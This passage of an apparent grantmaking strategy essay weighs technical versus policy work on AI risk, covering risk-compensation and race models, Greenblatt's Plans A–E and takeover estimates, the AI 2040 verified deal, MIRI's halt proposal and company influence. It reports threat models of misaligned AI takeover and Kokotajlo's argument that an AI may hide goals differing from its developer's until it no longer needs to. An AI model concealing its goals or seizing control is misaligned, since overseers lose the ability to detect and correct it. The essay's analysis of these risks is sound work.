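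Safety work can lead a company to build a more capable system even when there is no gap between the company's losses and the public's. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a model of a single company that would lose everything in a catastrophe. The company chooses how capable to make its system, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the company gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better its staff think life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The chance of survival multiplied by this benefit is highest when C = S − k, provided S is larger than k. Each extra unit of safety work therefore leads the company to add one unit of capability.

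When k = 1 and S = 1, the company builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61 per cent when S = 2 and to 47 per cent when S = 4. More safety work continues to lower it, but never below about 37 per cent. If k = 0, meaning the staff think life without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does.

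These results depend heavily on the assumption that more capability is always worth proportionally more to the company. If the benefit of capability has a ceiling, a company that reaches it has nothing to gain by trading further safety improvements for more capability. Aviation went through both stages. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so the first safety improvements increased the number of crashes by making flight worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. The essay concludes that in most cases risk compensation probably cancels only part of the benefit of safety improvements, partly because companies take time to respond.

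### Safety research in a race

Competition gives developers a further reason to turn safety gains into capability. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rival states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see its rival's level. In every round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level and then chooses whether to wait or deploy. If it deploys, it also chooses how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge.

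Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of victory but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state can reduce that risk by deploying a version one level below its knowledge, because it understands that version better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can win without risk, which gives it a reason to wait. Each state values victory at 0, defeat at −e and a disaster at −1. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity, and it lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

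In their model, when researchers make the most powerful available version safer, states can respond by deploying it instead of waiting. In one example, enmity is low (0.3), one state is a level ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the cautious version. If its risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

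Suppose researchers cut that risk from 21 per cent to 16 per cent. The paper's rules and settings imply that the chance of the race ending in disaster then rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, because the states stop waiting. If researchers go on to cut the risk to 6 per cent, the overall chance of disaster falls to about 6 per cent, which is still higher than before they began.

When enmity is higher, making the technology safer is more likely to help, because states that hate the thought of losing already take large risks and have less caution left to abandon. Reducing enmity never raises the minimum risk of disaster in the model, so diplomacy has a more dependable benefit than safety research, at least under these assumptions.

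Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard that fears defeat, and has some chance of winning with what it already knows, will risk deploying a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with less risk. A laggard with almost no chance of winning waits. Both states wait until one has mastered the technology, so the risk of disaster is zero, if enmity multiplied by the chance that a low-level deployment ends the race is at most twice the risk of the cautious version. This result holds for a limited range of the model's other settings, which the paper specifies.

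Their account of dangerous laggards has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, with three levels of maximum private risk. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. The experiment did not test whether safety research makes players more reckless, and the leaders of a state may not behave like participants in a game.

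#### How far to trust the race model

Stafford and colleagues tested several of their assumptions and found that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it and when there are more than two racers. The results also largely hold when no level of knowledge is completely safe. They still assume that research advances at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so a state cannot speed up by spending more. When the model has several possible outcomes, the paper focuses on the one with the lowest risk of disaster, but real rivals may fail to coordinate on it.

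A related model supports a milder warning, that competition between companies can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built the model with two other researchers, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version. A note to the announcement calls an increase in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because that would require the improvement to work at every level of performance and the race to have a particular mathematical form. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes a similar assumption about performance, since a single number sets the risk of the most powerful version at both levels short of mastery. Many real safety methods work well on today's models but less well on stronger ones, so they would give a racer less reason to push ahead.

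The more practical objection is that developers can become less cautious only if they are exercising some caution now. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that companies showed little "meaningful restraint", and that safety work is straightforwardly good while everyone is going as fast as possible. Its author largely agreed but thought there was a good chance this would change. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because those companies are already near the limit of what they can build.

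This complicates the toy model, in which adequacy means that developers use safety methods and a higher baseline always raises the return on technical work. A careful developer may also hold back capability for fear of an accident, and a partial safety improvement can weaken that fear. If it does, b falls as t rises. If each unit of technical effort lowers the chance of proper use by 0.2, with b starting at 0.3 and r = 1, the best technical share falls from 65 per cent to 54 per cent.

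The same reader pointed out that technical work can also have the opposite effect. Much of it helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are, which makes it less likely that an unusually optimistic developer will press ahead alone. If each unit raised proper use by 0.2, the best technical share would be 81 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of whether technical work as a whole raises or lowers proper use, but the direction clearly differs between projects. A test that reveals a danger tends to make companies more cautious, while a modest improvement to a system they were afraid to release may make them less so.

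Based on their results, Stafford and colleagues suggest only that scientists might sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they have made a large one, or work on a less powerful version of a technology so that states choose it over a riskier one. They do not claim that safety research on weapons is always harmful.

### Sign uncertainty in policy work

In the toy model, r is positive, so policy work can fail but cannot do harm. Luke Muehlhauser thought this assumption was wrong for many goals in AI governance. For example, he was unsure whether speeding up AI development would help by making politics less of a zero-sum contest or do harm by leaving less time to prepare.

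Muehlhauser gives the arithmetic in a footnote to his 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's grants. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. A second $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of achieving almost nothing, a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 20, or 20 units, so each unit costs twice as much, $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

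Such a grant can easily fall below a funder's minimum standard. A foundation that requires 30 units per $1 million would accept the grant that might achieve nothing and reject the one that might do harm, even though both have the same chance of a large success. The possible harm could also exceed the possible benefit. If the harm were 200 units, the expected value of the grant that might do harm would be zero.

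The toy model can account for the chance of harm by lowering r. If that chance halves the expected effect of policy work, as in Muehlhauser's example, r falls from 1 to 0.5 and, with b = 0.3, the best policy share falls from 35 per cent to 20. A funder can therefore believe that governments respond strongly to outside effort and still want little policy work, because it doesn't know which policies would help. It might first fund research to find out, and Open Philanthropy's early grants leaned towards research for this reason.

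Uncertainty about whether policy work will help or do harm affects some kinds of policy work much more than others. The value of a grant to lobby for a particular treaty depends on whether the treaty would help. Teaching officials how AI systems work is useful if better-informed officials would make better decisions, which seems more likely, though not certain.

### Could better policymaking make things worse?

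*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 forum post, makes a broader argument for doubting that better institutions reduce risk. It concerns policies that are not about AI, such as admitting more skilled immigrants, allowing denser housing around San Francisco, and building enough nuclear and renewable power to make energy cheap. Many economists would count these as signs of a competent government. The argument has four steps:

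1. These policies would bring advanced AI sooner, by putting more skilled people in technology centres, making experiments cheaper to run and giving investors more money to put into research.
2. The lost time would raise the risk from AI by more than faster alignment research would lower it.
3. The risk from AI outweighs every other consideration.
4. So people who worry about AI should not support these policies, and perhaps should oppose them.

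In the "valley", society is competent enough to grow faster but not competent enough to handle what it builds. Beyond the valley, it would manage both. The author finds the conclusion distasteful and lists several objections, but calls their combined weight "underwhelming".

That judgement seems too quick. The argument needs three effects to be large enough to matter: the effect of worried people on growth policy, the effect of that policy on when advanced AI arrives, and the effect of an earlier arrival on the chance of solving alignment. If each is small, their combined effect is very small. New housing and power stations also take years to build, so they will arrive too late to affect advanced AI if it is close. And a government that can get housing and immigration right may be more likely to get AI right as well, in which case there may be no valley. The post concedes that this last objection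 is more plausible for housing and immigration than for cheap energy, which probably helps large experiments more than safety research.

Other critics would reject the third step. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that almost nobody would accept devastating costs now because of a calculation about benefits over the next billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. The essay adds that experts still disagree about housing policy despite detailed research. This is a good reply to anyone who bases the third step on the distant future, but it has less force against someone who thinks AI may kill people alive today, because that claim needs only a forecast of the next few decades.

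A reader of the 2022 post doubted that the argument could change any decision. The reader argued that every powerful technology, from machine guns to nuclear weapons, has raised the same worry, and that the people who worry about these tools are not the ones who build them. On this view, people who worry can only try to make society wiser fast enough.

The argument is too weak to justify the foundation opposing better government. But it is a reason not to treat general improvements in government as a substitute for AI policy work, because a government that can build power stations will not automatically be able to oversee the AI systems that use their electricity.

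### Sign uncertainty in technical work

Muehlhauser had met sign uncertainty more often in governance than in technical grants, but he added that technical grants can have some too. The dangerous valley is one of four ways in which Guest and colleagues think alignment work could increase risk. They list the others in rough order of how much harm they expect, ahead of the valley or behind it:

- Alignment research may speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards. A finding about how to make a model follow instructions also makes the model more useful, which attracts investment and may help researchers to build the next one. Guest and colleagues think this is probably the largest of the four problems.
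- It may create a false sense of security, so that governments drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. They put this second and the dangerous valley third.
- It may help the wrong people. A system that does exactly what its developer wants is more dangerous if the developer wants to misuse it. They put this last.

They did not try to rank these rigorously, and they remain confident that institutions can manage the problems well enough that supporting alignment work is very beneficial overall. Most of their remedies are policies: outside audits, licences, security for the files that contain a model, and limits on access to large amounts of computing power. If those remedies are necessary, the case for technical work is weaker where governments cannot carry them out.

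Casper goes much further. He told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 5 to 10 per cent, and he worries more about a handful of companies gaining great power while the public loses it. If those companies are the main danger, making their systems more obedient could well be harmful. Casper still spends about half his time on technical work, mostly trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards for models that anyone can download. Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe near 50 per cent and fears that nobody will control the systems at all, thought that campaigning against alignment research was a serious mistake.

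The two disagree mainly about which failure is more likely. If companies would struggle to control a powerful system, alignment research reduces the greatest danger. If they would control it easily without being accountable to anyone, the same research adds to their power, and the next dollar is better spent on policy work that checks that power.

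## What different judgements of institutions recommend

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tries to estimate how much the danger from AI depends on how hard governments and companies work to avoid it. He sets out five levels of political will, meaning how willing governments and company leaders are to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk, and sketches a plan for each.

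| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| A | The main AI powers, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, taken from its lead over its rivals |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

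Greenblatt expects developers to eventually hand over much of their work to AI systems, including the work of making later systems safe. Under Plan A they can prepare for this slowly. Under Plan C the leading company spends its few months of lead on safety and then makes a fast and possibly "janky" handoff. Under Plan D the small team tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AIs and to make the handoff at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E hardly anyone is available to do even that, so the main task is to create more political will.

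In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk that misaligned AIs take over at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. His figure for Plan D was about 45 per cent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. The essay treats Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 per cent. He puts the risk under Plan C at about 20 per cent, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide to a later scenario that Greenblatt helped to write.

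### What the estimates imply

The later estimates allow a rough calculation of the overall risk. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28 per cent chance of being the path the world takes. Since his risk figures for Plans A and C are almost the same, suppose the risk is about 20 per cent in every future with more political will than Plan D. The main unknown is then the chance of Plan E. If it is 10 per cent, the overall risk of takeover is

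0.62 × 20% + 0.28 × 45% + 0.10 × 75% = 32.5%

The total is 27 per cent with no chance of Plan E and 38 per cent with a 20 per cent chance. These totals are approximate because the 75 per cent figure dates from 2025 and the definitions of the plans have changed slightly since.

We can use the same figures to estimate the value of more political will. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers the overall risk by 0.30 points. Moving it from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 0.25 points, but moving it from Plan C to Plan A lowers it by only 0.01. Even with the original risk estimate of 7 per cent for Plan A, the move from C to A would lower the risk by 0.13 points, about half as much as the move from D to C. On Greenblatt's numbers, most of the benefit comes once the leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety.

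Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The calculation supports him, but for a different reason in each case. A method that prevented a tenth of takeovers under Plan D would lower the overall risk by 0.1 × 45% × 28%, or about 1.3 percentage points. If Plan A has a 10 per cent chance, an equally successful method that needs Plan A's ten years would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Under Plan C, which has a 15 per cent chance, the reduction would be 0.3 points. Plan D is therefore the situation most worth preparing for, while Plan C is valuable mainly as something to move towards. The calculation does not show whether people inside the companies can bring about either plan.

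Working on a treaty could still be worthwhile under this calculation, because moving a point of probability straight from Plan D to Plan A is worth 0.26 points, slightly more than moving one from D to C. The choice between lobbying governments and persuading a company therefore depends on which is easier, and Greenblatt's estimates can't show which is.

The head of CeSIA thinks Greenblatt's framework treats political will as too fixed. On this view, most policymakers have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, so their inaction is poor evidence of how they would respond to one. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks developers could avoid much of the problem with about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard. But he has become far more pessimistic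 about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

If Shlegeris is right, political will is scarcer than ideas. The essay's author discloses running an organisation that does this sort of advocacy, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It assumes that the known measures are nearly enough, and researchers who otherwise agree about almost everything disagree about whether they are.

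### Similar doubts about governments, different doubts about alignment

The clearest evidence of this disagreement comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a verified deal between the United States and China, which it calls Plan A. Greenblatt, one of its six authors, can without contradicting himself recommend the deal to governments and advise most researchers to prepare for a world without one.

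Hamamoto reports that five of the authors gave odds for each plan, and that all five thought Plan D the most likely. In *AI 2040* this means that companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety. Greenblatt put its chance at 28 per cent, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, at 30, and Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison of plans, at 25. So the three have similar doubts about institutions. Their estimates of takeover risk are much further apart:

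| | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan C | Risk under Plan A | Gain from D to C | Gain from C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 45% | 20% | 19% | 25 points | 1 point |
| Lifland | 75% | 60% | 28% | 15 points | 32 points |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 70% | 19–30% | 20 points | 40–51 points |

The table combines estimates for slightly different versions of each plan, so small differences mean little. Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers. But the differences in the last column are too large to be explained by the varying definitions. Greenblatt expects several months of serious work by one company to achieve nearly as much as a decade under a treaty, whereas Kokotajlo expects the company to fail more often than not.

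These estimates lead to different grants even if the foundation's opinion of governments stays the same. Suppose its $10 million could either raise the chance of success under Plan D by a tenth of its current value or move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Nobody knows whether $10 million would be enough for either. Greenblatt's figures favour the technical project, which would raise the chance of success from 55 to 60.5 per cent in the 28 per cent of futures that follow Plan D, a gain of 1.5 points overall. The treaty project would gain 0.26 points. Kokotajlo's figures favour the treaty project, which would gain between 0.6 and 0.7 points. The technical project would raise the chance of success under Plan D only from 10 to 11 per cent, an overall gain of 0.3 points.

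In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he thinks a few months are too short. His main reason is that an AI clever enough to know that its goals differ from its developer's may hide the difference until it no longer needs to, so the developer cannot simply test, find the fault and fix it. He also expects developers to change their methods several times before they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts. Some of those changes will force them to stop and redo earlier work, and the delays will add up. Finally, some safety measures take time, however much a company spends.

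The plans also differ in how much safety work gets done. In Lifland's comparison, researchers spend 200 years of combined working time on safety under Plan D and a million years under Plan A. Plan A also provides 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Even so, he thinks Plan A fails more than a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone in ten years. He is more hopeful if they first get honest AIs that are about as capable as human researchers and can work on the problem in enormous numbers at a hundred times human speed.

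The forum essay *Different senses of alignment by default* describes an intermediate position called "tractable alignment". On this view, safe systems will not appear without special effort, but targeted research, feasible policies and more concern among company staff could together be enough. Someone who holds this view has reason to fund both technical work and regulation.

Nobody has aligned a system much more capable than people, so it isn't clear who is right about how long that would take. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about hidden failures, since a test cannot catch a fault that the system deliberately hides from it. But that argument doesn't show that the risk is 70 per cent rather than 20. Evidence on how fast alignment is progressing may be more useful to the researcher with three job offers than another year of watching governments.

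### The verified deal in *AI 2040*

In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Hamamoto describes how the two countries check on each other. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their major purchases and sales of AI chips. Analysts compare the declarations, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. All new training stops in the meantime, but companies can keep running their existing models in data centres fitted with devices that confirm nobody is training new ones.

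Training starts again in 2030 under four principles. Developers slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all their research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. By 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field. Developers then pause again to work on alignment with the help of those systems, and move on carefully towards superintelligence in 2040. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

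Reversibility matters because the world would keep building chips during the slowdown. If the deal broke down later, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go faster than before. To prevent this, each power in the scenario builds its new data centres where it cannot easily defend them, China in Canada and America in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed and one side moved to seize the other's centres, the owner would destroy them.

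The plan is unlikely to happen even by its authors' estimates, which range from 3 to 15 per cent in Lifland's comparison. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for something like it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if the plan does go ahead. Low odds aren't enough to reject the plan, since a funder's choice can affect how much they rise, but they make objections to its workability more serious.

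Some of those objections concern what happens if one side cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a delay of a few days in destroying the cheat's data centres could be fatal. The cheat might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms on its chips and prepared troops to defend the sites. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the verification system. Forethought suggests that every country should keep its armed forces away from its own data centres, and that AIs everywhere should refuse to help find such weaknesses, though both remedies would also need agreement and enforcement.

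The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, worries most that the deal will end before a slow plan is finished. Hamamoto says Alexander compares it to nuclear arms control, where the START agreements held for decades but expired completely in 2026. Alexander also points out that a deal of this kind stops working once people can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, because inspectors could no longer find it all.

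Verification also does not settle the political bargain. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies before negotiating with China.

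Friedman's objection is the most damaging, because better inspection technology cannot resolve it. The authors have partly moved away from the sequence he criticises, suggesting in August 2026 that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Kokotajlo thinks this would also slow China, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. He told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting the share to about 10 per cent would slow the race considerably.

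Domestic regulation would achieve less than the full deal. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 55 per cent with domestic regulation, compared with 75 per cent under Plan D and 28 per cent under Plan A. But domestic regulation requires only one government to act, and a campaign for a treaty might lead to it even if no treaty followed.

### MIRI and the case for a halt

MIRI, which employs Yudkowsky, has little faith in institutions and spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment, but in 2024 it made policy and public communication its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments could agree to stop frontier development for a very long time.

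To reach this conclusion, MIRI only had to think that a rushed technical solution was even less likely than an agreement, not that governments were competent. In the foundation's example, MIRI's view is an extreme version of Kokotajlo's case. If the chance of success under Plan D is 1 per cent, making success a tenth more likely raises that chance only to 1.1 per cent, so even a small increase in the chance of an international halt is worth more.

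Duleba (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less will prevent disaster. MIRI changed its staff and work to match. In a forum thread started by Roko, a member of its communications team described a new technical governance team, some work in Washington and much less alignment research than before. Readers of MIRI's strategy update wondered how easily its employees could make the change, since it may have hired many of them for their technical skill and their optimism about alignment. The researcher choosing between three jobs would face a similar problem, because the more valuable work may not be what she is good at.

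MIRI's researchers have since proposed a detailed international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, measured in computing operations, and restricts research that could lead to dangerous systems. Governments would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. People could still use today's safe AI systems.

A halt has a clear advantage for people who distrust institutions because its rule is simple. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide whether a new system is safe enough to build. Under a halt, they mostly have to find chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs. *AI 2040* grants that well-meaning regulators without much expertise are less likely to botch a halt. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, two MIRI researchers, reached a similar view when they compared four strategies.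 *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* reads their report as saying that "Off Switch and Halt" depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding.

*AI 2040* says that a halt, which it calls Plan S, might be better than its own plan. It still prefers its own plan because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. During that time, alignment researchers would have only today's AI systems to study and to help them, so the next race might begin with little more safety knowledge than the last. MIRI's own diagnosis lends weight to this objection, because if governments are as short-sighted as Yudkowsky believes, they may not keep up an expensive ban for decades.

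Supporters of a halt can answer that building expert-level AIs to solve alignment is the dangerous step. Dozens of companies would have to handle those systems for years without a serious mistake, and the systems might be poor at the original thinking that alignment needs. The two plans also differ on research. *AI 2040* has developers publish their algorithms, whereas MIRI would restrict dangerous research, partly because a much more efficient algorithm would make it harder to control AI by controlling chips.

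People who prefer a halt and people who prefer a managed slowdown agree on several early steps. Both plans need governments to track chips, and both need devices that show what a data centre is doing. The foundation could fund that work without deciding which treaty it wants. A public fight between the two groups could hurt both. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* warns that when groups that look alike to outsiders call each other wrong, everyone else gets an excuse to ignore them all.

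### One developer ending the race alone

Some people who distrusted governments had earlier hoped to do without them. One careful developer would build an AI safe enough for a single large task and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky called this a pivotal act, and his usual illustration was an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. The plan needs no treaty or competent regulator, but the developer must solve at least a limited form of alignment before any rival builds a dangerous AI. By 2024, MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time.

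Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force gives them good reason to fear it, which makes cooperation harder and a race more likely. He also thought that supporters of such plans gave up on outside institutions too early. A developer with an AI powerful enough to stop every other project could use it to demonstrate the danger, and governments could then act with more legitimacy than any company has.

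Critch's first argument seems right even if his hopes for governments are too high. Rivals can respond to a company's intentions long before it has the power to carry them out. His second argument is weaker if the dangerous systems are only weeks away, because governments would have little time to respond to a demonstration. But in that case the developer would also have very little time to make sure its own AI was safe.

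In *AI 2040*, Plan B is a government version of the same idea. The United States merges its main AI companies into one project that the president ultimately controls, sabotages China's programme and uses the extra lead to work on safety. Other countries ask how they can check what the Americans are doing and get no satisfying answer. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

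Lifland puts the takeover risk under Plan B at 50 per cent, lower than under Plans C and D, but that figure leaves out many of the plan's problems. The authors also fear that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The result would be all the dangers of the present race, plus more concentrated power and an earlier conflict.

### When government action could raise the risk

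Other critics think that even much milder government action could be dangerous. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but still prefers light regulation. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his reasons: a bias towards action produces bad rules that are hard to undo, and the American government is too incompetent and self-serving to be trusted.

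The essay replies that the real disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. If takeover is about as likely as not, doing nothing is far more dangerous than bad rules. Suppose a law would cut the takeover risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points of risk from other causes, such as a government that abuses its new powers. If the takeover risk is 45 per cent, the law removes 9 points and is clearly worth having. If the risk is 5 per cent, it removes 1 point and does more harm than good.

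That reply answers only half of Ball's argument, because he also doubts that the government would do the job well. Suppose the takeover risk is 45 per cent, and the law has only a one-in-four chance of working but brings the 3 points of extra risk either way. It then saves 2.25 points on average, which is less than it adds, so it is a bad law even at that level of takeover risk. Someone can be very worried about AI and still oppose a particular law if they expect officials to cause its side effects but probably not deliver its benefits.

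Officials may also respond to warnings by speeding up AI development. The CeSIA essay accepts that warnings without concrete proposals can backfire, leading people to race or to start new companies, as happened with OpenAI. But it says advocates now have specific requests, such as support for enforcing the AI Act's code of practice. Such requests help with undecided officials, but much less with a defence ministry that already sees itself in a race.

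The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, since a treaty or a national project would give governments more control over AI, and a ruler could misuse AI to stay in office indefinitely. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that dealing with something this large often has real downsides but refuses to equate such measures with authoritarianism. Power could also become concentrated without them. *AI 2040* shares Casper's worry and warns that under Plan D a chief executive or a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. The plan it proposes tries to limit this danger by making developers publish the values they train into their systems and by letting many countries and companies catch up, while Plan B includes neither protection.

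These objections apply most strongly to measures such as a ban on large training runs, which could be hard to reverse and might bring a new inspection agency with wide powers. There is less risk of locking in a mistake with rules that protect whistleblowers, make developers disclose what they are building, or let governments hire people who understand AI. Kokotajlo recommends several of these measures as first steps towards his deal. A foundation that shares Ball's low opinion of government would also find these measures the easiest policy work to justify.

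## Working through AI companies

If governments regulate AI only after developers have built the most dangerous systems, the rules cannot change how those systems were built. The outcome then depends on how many people at a handful of companies work on safety, how much computing power they get, and whether company leaders listen to them. An outsider can publish a better way of monitoring AI agents, but only the company can run it on its unreleased models.

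One decision by a company's leaders can move more people into safety and security work than a large grant could fund. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to this work by the end of November and was moving more than 100 others. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, the foundation's $10 million would pay for 33 of them for one year. Someone who made Anthropic's decision even slightly more likely may have done as much good as the grant would, though it would be very hard to find out who did.

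### Taking a job on a safety team

For the researcher with three offers, the value of the company job depends partly on who would take it if she refused. Suppose she would do 100 units of useful work a year and the runner-up would do 80. Suppose also that access to unreleased models and more computing power makes a unit of work at the company worth m times as much as one at the university.

If the runner-up would otherwise leave safety research, her joining the company adds 20m units, while her taking the university post adds 100, so she should join only if m is greater than 5. If the runner-up would take the university post instead, the total is 100m + 80 when she joins and 80m + 100 when she doesn't, so she should join if m is greater than 1.

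The second case is more likely if the field has more jobs than people. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". But the post also suggests that many people, especially staff at frontier companies, could do more by starting their own projects. That advice probably suits experienced staff better than someone who has just finished a doctorate.

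Staff can also influence decisions outside their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is some of the best public evidence that people inside a company can stop a product's release.

Leaving a company may also have an effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown as a response to Coxon. Amodei might have written something similar anyway, but the same complaint from an outsider would probably have received less attention.

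### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence over the decisions of OpenAI, then a non-profit, by funding it. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced funding of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

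Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation devoted only to reducing risk. It also hoped to make safety research more respectable and to learn which other projects were worth funding. At the end of the three years, it would ask whether OpenAI was doing a significant amount to reduce risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it get there.

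Open Philanthropy's prediction about OpenAI's importance was right, but its judgement of OpenAI's leaders looks worse. It had called them "highly value-aligned" with itself, but in 2021 seven employees left to found Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the seven left mainly because they believed OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Personal conflicts also played a part. One of the seven was Dario Amodei, who had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made the grant.

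The board seat may still have been useful. A director who talks managers out of a bad decision leaves little evidence, and OpenAI might have been less careful without Karnofsky. But outsiders would struggle to identify a decision he changed, and a funder deciding whether to repeat the experiment needs some evidence of that kind.

The grant may also have sped up OpenAI's work. Defenders of the grant can answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, but that also weakens the case for the grant, because a company that can easily replace a funder has less reason to listen to one. Soon after the announcement, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than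 all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The foundation could hardly copy this approach now. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The foundation's whole budget would have bought about 1/8,000 of the shares sold.

### Writing a company's safety policy

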